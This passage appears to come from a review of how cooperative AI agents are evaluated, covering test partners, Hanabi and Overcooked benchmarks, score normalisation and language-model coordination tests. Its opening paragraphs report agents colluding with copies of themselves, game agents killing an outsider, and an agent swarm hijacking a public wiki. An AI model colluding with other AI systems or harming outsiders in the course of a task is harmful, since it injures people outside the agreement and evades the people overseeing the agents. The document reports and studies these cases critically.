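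In the clearest experimental example, from the Melting Pot contest, two agents killed the outsider before sharing the territory. The contest shows that designers will produce such behaviour, deliberately or not, when outsiders don't count towards the score. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the agents were game-playing programs and the problem was worst among those with hand-written rules.

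Two entries in the Concordia contest tried something similar with a language model. One looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and the other changed its strategy when it identified potential colluders. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26, counting the baseline, so these strategies brought no obvious advantage. That is not very reassuring, though, because the model often failed to follow its own plans.

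Agents have also harmed outsiders in the real world. Paliskara and colleagues cite a swarm of OpenAI agents that hijacked a public German wiki in the spring of 2026 as a case where agents caused harm even though they shared a goal. The people who ran the wiki did not share that goal, and better cooperation among the agents would not have protected them.

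## Which partners a test should use, and how to read the scores

The ranking in the Concordia contest changed when the leading agents met different partners, and this can happen even when everyone has the same goal. A cooperation score depends on both the agent and its test partners, so it means little unless the reader knows who those partners were.

### The same agents with different partners

Chirra and colleagues retested four kinds of older Hanabi agent with several kinds of partner. The table gives average scores out of 25, counting lost games as zero.

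| Training method | Own copies | Other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, six levels | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

The high entropy bonus raised the inter-seed score by nearly 9 points, but not the score with bots trained on human games. Of the two versions of off-belief learning, the one with the higher inter-seed score does worse with those bots. All four methods fail with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows written human conventions. Separate runs of a method can evidently converge on a way of playing that no human uses.

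The four-level agents score 14 points more with the bots trained on human games than with the Will-Hanabi bot, although both kinds of outside bot are based on the H-group conventions. One likely reason is that the bots trained on human games learned from players with varied styles and take their partner's earlier moves into account. The Will-Hanabi bot follows a fixed set of rules, so it probably works less well with a partner that doesn't follow them.

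In 2019, *The Hanabi Challenge* paired learned agents from separate training runs, and they scored only slightly above zero on average. Researchers then spent several years closing the gap between these scores and the scores agents get with the partners they trained with. A reader who saw only the scores for pairs from separate runs would conclude that learned agents can now play Hanabi with strangers.

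### What each kind of partner can show

| Test partner | What a high score is evidence of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, other seeds | Chance events in training do not lead to incompatible conventions | All runs share code, and perhaps habits that come with it |
| Other training methods | The agent copes with conventions its own method would not produce | The methods may be close relatives |
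| Scripted agents | The agent can work with a known, specified behaviour | The designer may leave out behaviours that matter |
| Other developers' models | The agent can work with partners it may meet in use | The models may share training data, and newer ones soon replace them |
| Models of humans | The agent can work with human-like play, in a test others can repeat | They imitate only the people in the records |
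| People | The agent can work with people like the participants | Trials are expensive and short, and people differ and learn |

A pool of agents made by different methods may be less varied than it looks. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, paired publicly available Hanabi agents with one another. Four-level off-belief agents had the best scores with their own copies (24.2) and with other agents trained by the same method (23.9), but averaged only 13.5 with agents made by other methods. An Other-Play agent scored 23.9, 23.0 and 16.4 in the same three tests. Several other agents in the pool were built on SAD, the same earlier program as the Other-Play agent, so its higher score in the last test may partly reflect their similarity to it.

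Test partners can be varied and kept out of training yet still not represent the partners an agent will meet. Chirra and colleagues make this argument, and they used only bots based on human play as their outside Hanabi partners. Those bots suit an agent that will play with people, but an agent that will mostly exchange messages with other companies' models needs different test partners.

### A benchmark built from human games

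In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built the bots trained on human games. Their benchmark, AH2AC2, uses them as a cheap, repeatable substitute for people.

The researchers started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. They first trained neural networks to predict each player's next move, which is known as behavioural cloning. Imitation alone is brittle because one unusual move can lead to a position unlike any in the training games. When these networks played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games.

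The researchers then trained the networks further in self-play, minimising:

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × difference from the imitating network

The weight λ sets how closely the bot must keep to human-like play. After this step, the bots lost fewer than 1% of games when playing with copies of themselves. The two-player bots still predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time, compared with 66% to 71% before, and they gave hints about as often as people did.

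Dizdarević and colleagues keep the bots on a server to stop researchers from tuning their agents to the test. A researcher registers an experiment in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games. The benchmark provides only 3,079 human games for training.

The best entry in two-player games was a four-level off-belief agent, which scored 21.04 without using human data. Chirra and colleagues later reported 19.70, which is the average for four such agents. More human data improved the score of an agent trained as a best response to an imitation of people. It scored 19.41 when the imitation was trained on the released games and 22.59 when it was trained on the whole collection.

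The bots represent experienced players who know a published set of conventions, so a good score with them is weak evidence that an agent can play well with a beginner. The bots may also be unreliable at predicting what people do when a game goes badly. The lowest score among the released games is 13, so none was lost, and *The Hanabi Challenge* had already noted that online players often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the bots in live games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

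### Choosing partners by the responses they need

Most tasks have no archive of 100,000 human games. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate test partners without human data, as follows:

1. They give each candidate partner extra rewards or penalties for certain events, such as picking up an onion. The candidate also keeps the ordinary game reward, so that it has no reason to sabotage the game.
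2. They train each candidate alongside an agent that receives only the ordinary reward. This second agent becomes an approximate best response to the candidate.
3. They count how often each event happens when the two play together, and use the counts to describe the best response.
4. They choose the set of candidates whose best responses differ most.
5. They add half-trained versions of the chosen partners, which score about half as much, so that the test includes different levels of skill.

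The fourth step measures variety with the determinant of a table of similarities between the partners' best responses. For two partners whose best responses have similarity *s* (1 for identical, 0 for nothing in common), the determinant is 1 − *s*². If two cooks carry onions round opposite sides of a counter but need the same help, *s* is 1 and the variety is 0, so the second cook adds nothing to the test.

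Wang and colleagues compared this test with a trial with people by using both to rank five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens. The table shows how closely the ranking from each kind of artificial partner matched the ranking from people's scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models imitating people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
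| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, a method called COLE ranked first with self-play partners but fourth with people. Another method, HSP, ranked first with people but fourth with self-play partners, so a developer who tested only with self-play partners would have chosen the wrong method for working with people.

The evidence is thin, since with only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1. ZSC-Eval may also favour HSP, because HSP makes its training partners by altering their rewards, much as ZSC-Eval makes its test partners. The designer still has to choose the events, so the test will never include a partner whose habits concern something the designer left out.

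### Raw scores and shares of the best possible

Some partners limit the score whatever the agent does. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each score by the best one achievable with that partner:

share = *J*(agent, partner) ÷ *J*(best response, partner)

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each play with a strong partner and a weak one, with these results:

| Partner | Best possible score | Agent A | Agent B |
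|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 160 (share 0.80) | 130 (share 0.65) |
| Weak | 20 | 8 (share 0.40) | 14 (share 0.70) |
| Average | | 84 (share 0.60) | 72 (share 0.675) |

Agent A has the higher raw average and agent B the higher average share. A restaurant owner who wants as much soup as possible, and expects the two partners to appear equally often, should choose agent A. A researcher who wants to know which agent adapts better to its partner has reason to prefer agent B. The weak partner hardly affects the raw average, because at most 20 points depend on that partner.

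Wang and colleagues measured performance as shares and found that existing methods do worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. This may not show in raw scores, because a team with an expert may score well even when the agent contributes little.

The best possible score is the weak point because researchers have to estimate it. *JaxAHT* trains a separate PPO agent with each test partner, then estimates the best possible score with each partner as the highest that any of these agents reaches. Agents trained with varied partners sometimes beat the estimate for a partner they never trained with. This is probably because some partners are hard to learn from when an agent trains only with them, and experience with others helps.

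Such an error can change the result. In the example, if someone finds a policy that scores 50 with the weak partner, agent A's average share falls to 0.48 and agent B's to 0.465, so agent A now leads on both measures. *JaxAHT* raised its estimates to the best score seen, but the true maximum may be higher. Training methods that choose partners by regret also depend on this estimate.

### Comparing methods with equal budgets

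Published comparisons also depend on how much tuning and training each method received. *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 settings for each method on each of five tasks, and chose among them using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test. It also fixed the amount of training. Methods that create their own partners usually got 195 million steps, and methods that learn from a ready-made population got 30 million.

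ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi did best overall. Each came first on at least one task, but none came first on all of them. FCP's result is surprising because researchers had designed several of the newer methods to overcome its limitations. Earlier comparisons may have given the methods less equal budgets. COLE was often the weakest, and did best with partners trained by ordinary self-play, which fits its ranking in ZSC-Eval.

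*JaxAHT* also compares ordinary PPO with LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that build an explicit model of the partner. All three did about equally well in two foraging tasks. In a small version of Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did much better.

The researchers attribute this to roles. If one cook carries onions, the other should deliver dishes, and vice versa, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. In foraging it changes less, and an agent with a memory may learn what it needs to know about its partner without a separate model. In the small version of Hanabi, learning to model the partner may have interfered with learning to score. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

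### What people want from a partner

People can score equally well with two partners and still have very different opinions of them. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a learned Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Participants did not know which was which. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, the Other-Play agent had earlier set the record Hanabi score with an unfamiliar AI partner, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it and to prefer it.

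Siu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people's scores with SmartBot and with the learned Other-Play agent, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure and mostly viewed the learned agent negatively. The AI-only tests of 2025 favored the Other-Play agent, which averaged 16.4 with agents made by other methods, while SmartBot averaged 10.4.

The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues also had 241 people play with a range of Hanabi agents. The final score only weakly predicted how much they liked a partner. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were and how often it made a move that looked plainly wrong, such as discarding a card it knew it could play. An agent's average score with agents built with other methods was also a better predictor, despite the SmartBot result. Tests with artificial partners therefore help somewhat to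 predict human opinion, but a developer can't rely on them to choose between two particular agents.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires to measure such opinions more consistently, using three studies with 409 participants. In one study, 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

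### The convention gap

One reason an agent can suit other agents but not people is that people read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this by comparing how often a played card fails with how often it should fail if hints meant only what they literally state:

convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

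Suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. A player who often succeeds with such cards is probably learning from the partner's choice of hint. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap between predicted and actual failures averages zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what happens in the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

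They applied the measure to recorded games between people, recorded games between people and three AI partners from a 2017 study, and simulated games between rule-based agents.

| Who played the card | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Person with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Person with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
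| Person with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agent with a rule-based agent | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular next move from the person, while Outer just gives informative hints. Cards that people played straight after a hint from Outer failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% after a hint from either of the others. People apparently took "this card is blue" to mean "play it", which was a reasonable reading with Full but a bad one with Outer. The difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different partners.

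The rule-based agents mostly avoided the problem by playing cards that were certain to succeed, which they did in 82% of their plays. Testing such agents only with each other would reveal very little about how people will interpret their hints.

A large gap alone isn't a sign of good play. Full's own plays had a gap of 16.9 points and failed 15% of the time, whereas Outer took almost no risks and almost never failed. Gaps also occur without people, as off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves had gaps ranging from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. The records are also uneven, since two participants supplied 53% of the human plays with AI partners. The differences between partners remained when those two were excluded.

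In the same games, which group scored higher on average also depends on the scoring rule. If a team that loses all its lives scores zero, pairs of rule-based agents average 10.7 points and people with AI partners average 7.2. If teams keep the points they had, the averages are 11.7 and 12.1.

### "Zero-shot" tests of language models

In research on language models, "zero-shot" usually means that a model attempts a task without training or examples for it. The term doesn't imply that the model's partners are unfamiliar, and many "zero-shot" benchmarks for language-model agents team a model with copies of itself.

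*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents one such benchmark, ALEM. Three agents explore a newly generated world where they mine, build, trade and fight. In some tasks they must act at the same moment, and in others one agent must quickly finish what another has started. The main test covers 13 models, each teamed with copies of itself.

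ALEM scores coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones, which helps distinguish teamwork from skill. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the available reward on ordinary tasks and 17.5% on coordination tasks. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good on ordinary tasks, at 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% on coordination. Both models are several generations old, so these figures can't be used to judge the best models of late 2026.

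Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams. On average, these scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did with their own copies, and 1.1 points higher on ordinary tasks. The higher score on ordinary tasks could arise without any cooperation, because a team gets credit for an achievement if any member manages it. One strong agent can therefore raise the team's score above the average of its three members.

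Every mixed team lost some coordination, but the size of the loss depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the three agents rotated roles. The same models scored 11.9% when teamed with copies of themselves. This evidence is early, since it comes from six teams that mostly played ten games each, but it suggests that scores from teams of copies overstate how well a model will coordinate with a different one.

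Mixed teams of language models may still be too alike to stand in for strangers, because their training text overlaps so much. A test that includes people or older kinds of program would cover a wider range of partners, but it needs software that can run them together. In *MOSAIC*, Mousa, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 23 earlier tools and found none built to compare trained policies, language models and people in the same environment. Their own platform supports such comparisons.

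Language models may also have read about the benchmark. Researchers can check for this by quizzing the models, as Chirra and colleagues did with OvercookedV2. They can also add rules that make the known solutions insufficient, as Tessera and colleagues did in ALEM, which builds on Craftax, an older game the models may know. Gemma 4 31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the full Craftax rules and 8.8% when also given ALEM's own coordination rules and cues, so knowing the original game was not enough. This protection weakens once solutions to the new benchmark appear online and enter later models' training data.

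### Averages and rare failures

An average may not show whether an agent is mediocre with everyone or usually good and occasionally disastrous. The two-player results from AH2AC2 include both the mean and the median, which is the middle score when the games are ranked by score.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
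| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | 9.91 | 0 |

FCP and Other-Play have almost the same mean, but Other-Play's median is 3 points higher, so Other-Play must have had more very bad games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, lost at least half of its 100 games. To reach a mean of 9.91, it must have averaged about 20 points or more in the rest, so the mean is a poor summary of how it played.

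Some ways of averaging remove the failures altogether. ZSC-Eval's main score is the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few extreme values don't dominate. Suppose one agent gets a share of 0.95 with nine partners out of ten and 0 with the tenth, while a steadier agent gets 0.75 with all ten. The first agent scores higher on both the interquartile mean (0.95 to 0.75) and the ordinary average (0.855 to 0.75). But if it meets 20 partners drawn at random from the same mix, it has an 88% chance of failing completely at least once.

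Which agent is better depends on how much harm a failure does. A spoiled soup does little harm, so the agent with the higher average score should rank first. If a failure means a collision or a deleted database, the steadier agent is the better choice.

Reporting an agent's score with its worst partner would reveal such failures, but it creates other problems. Adding partners to a test can lower the worst score but never raise it, so an agent tested with 50 partners will tend to look worse than one tested with five. If scores are reported in raw points, a single partner that can hardly cook gives every agent almost the same low minimum. Dividing each score by an estimate of the best score possible with that partner largely corrects for this, provided the estimate is good. The minimum still covers only the partners that the test's designers thought to include.
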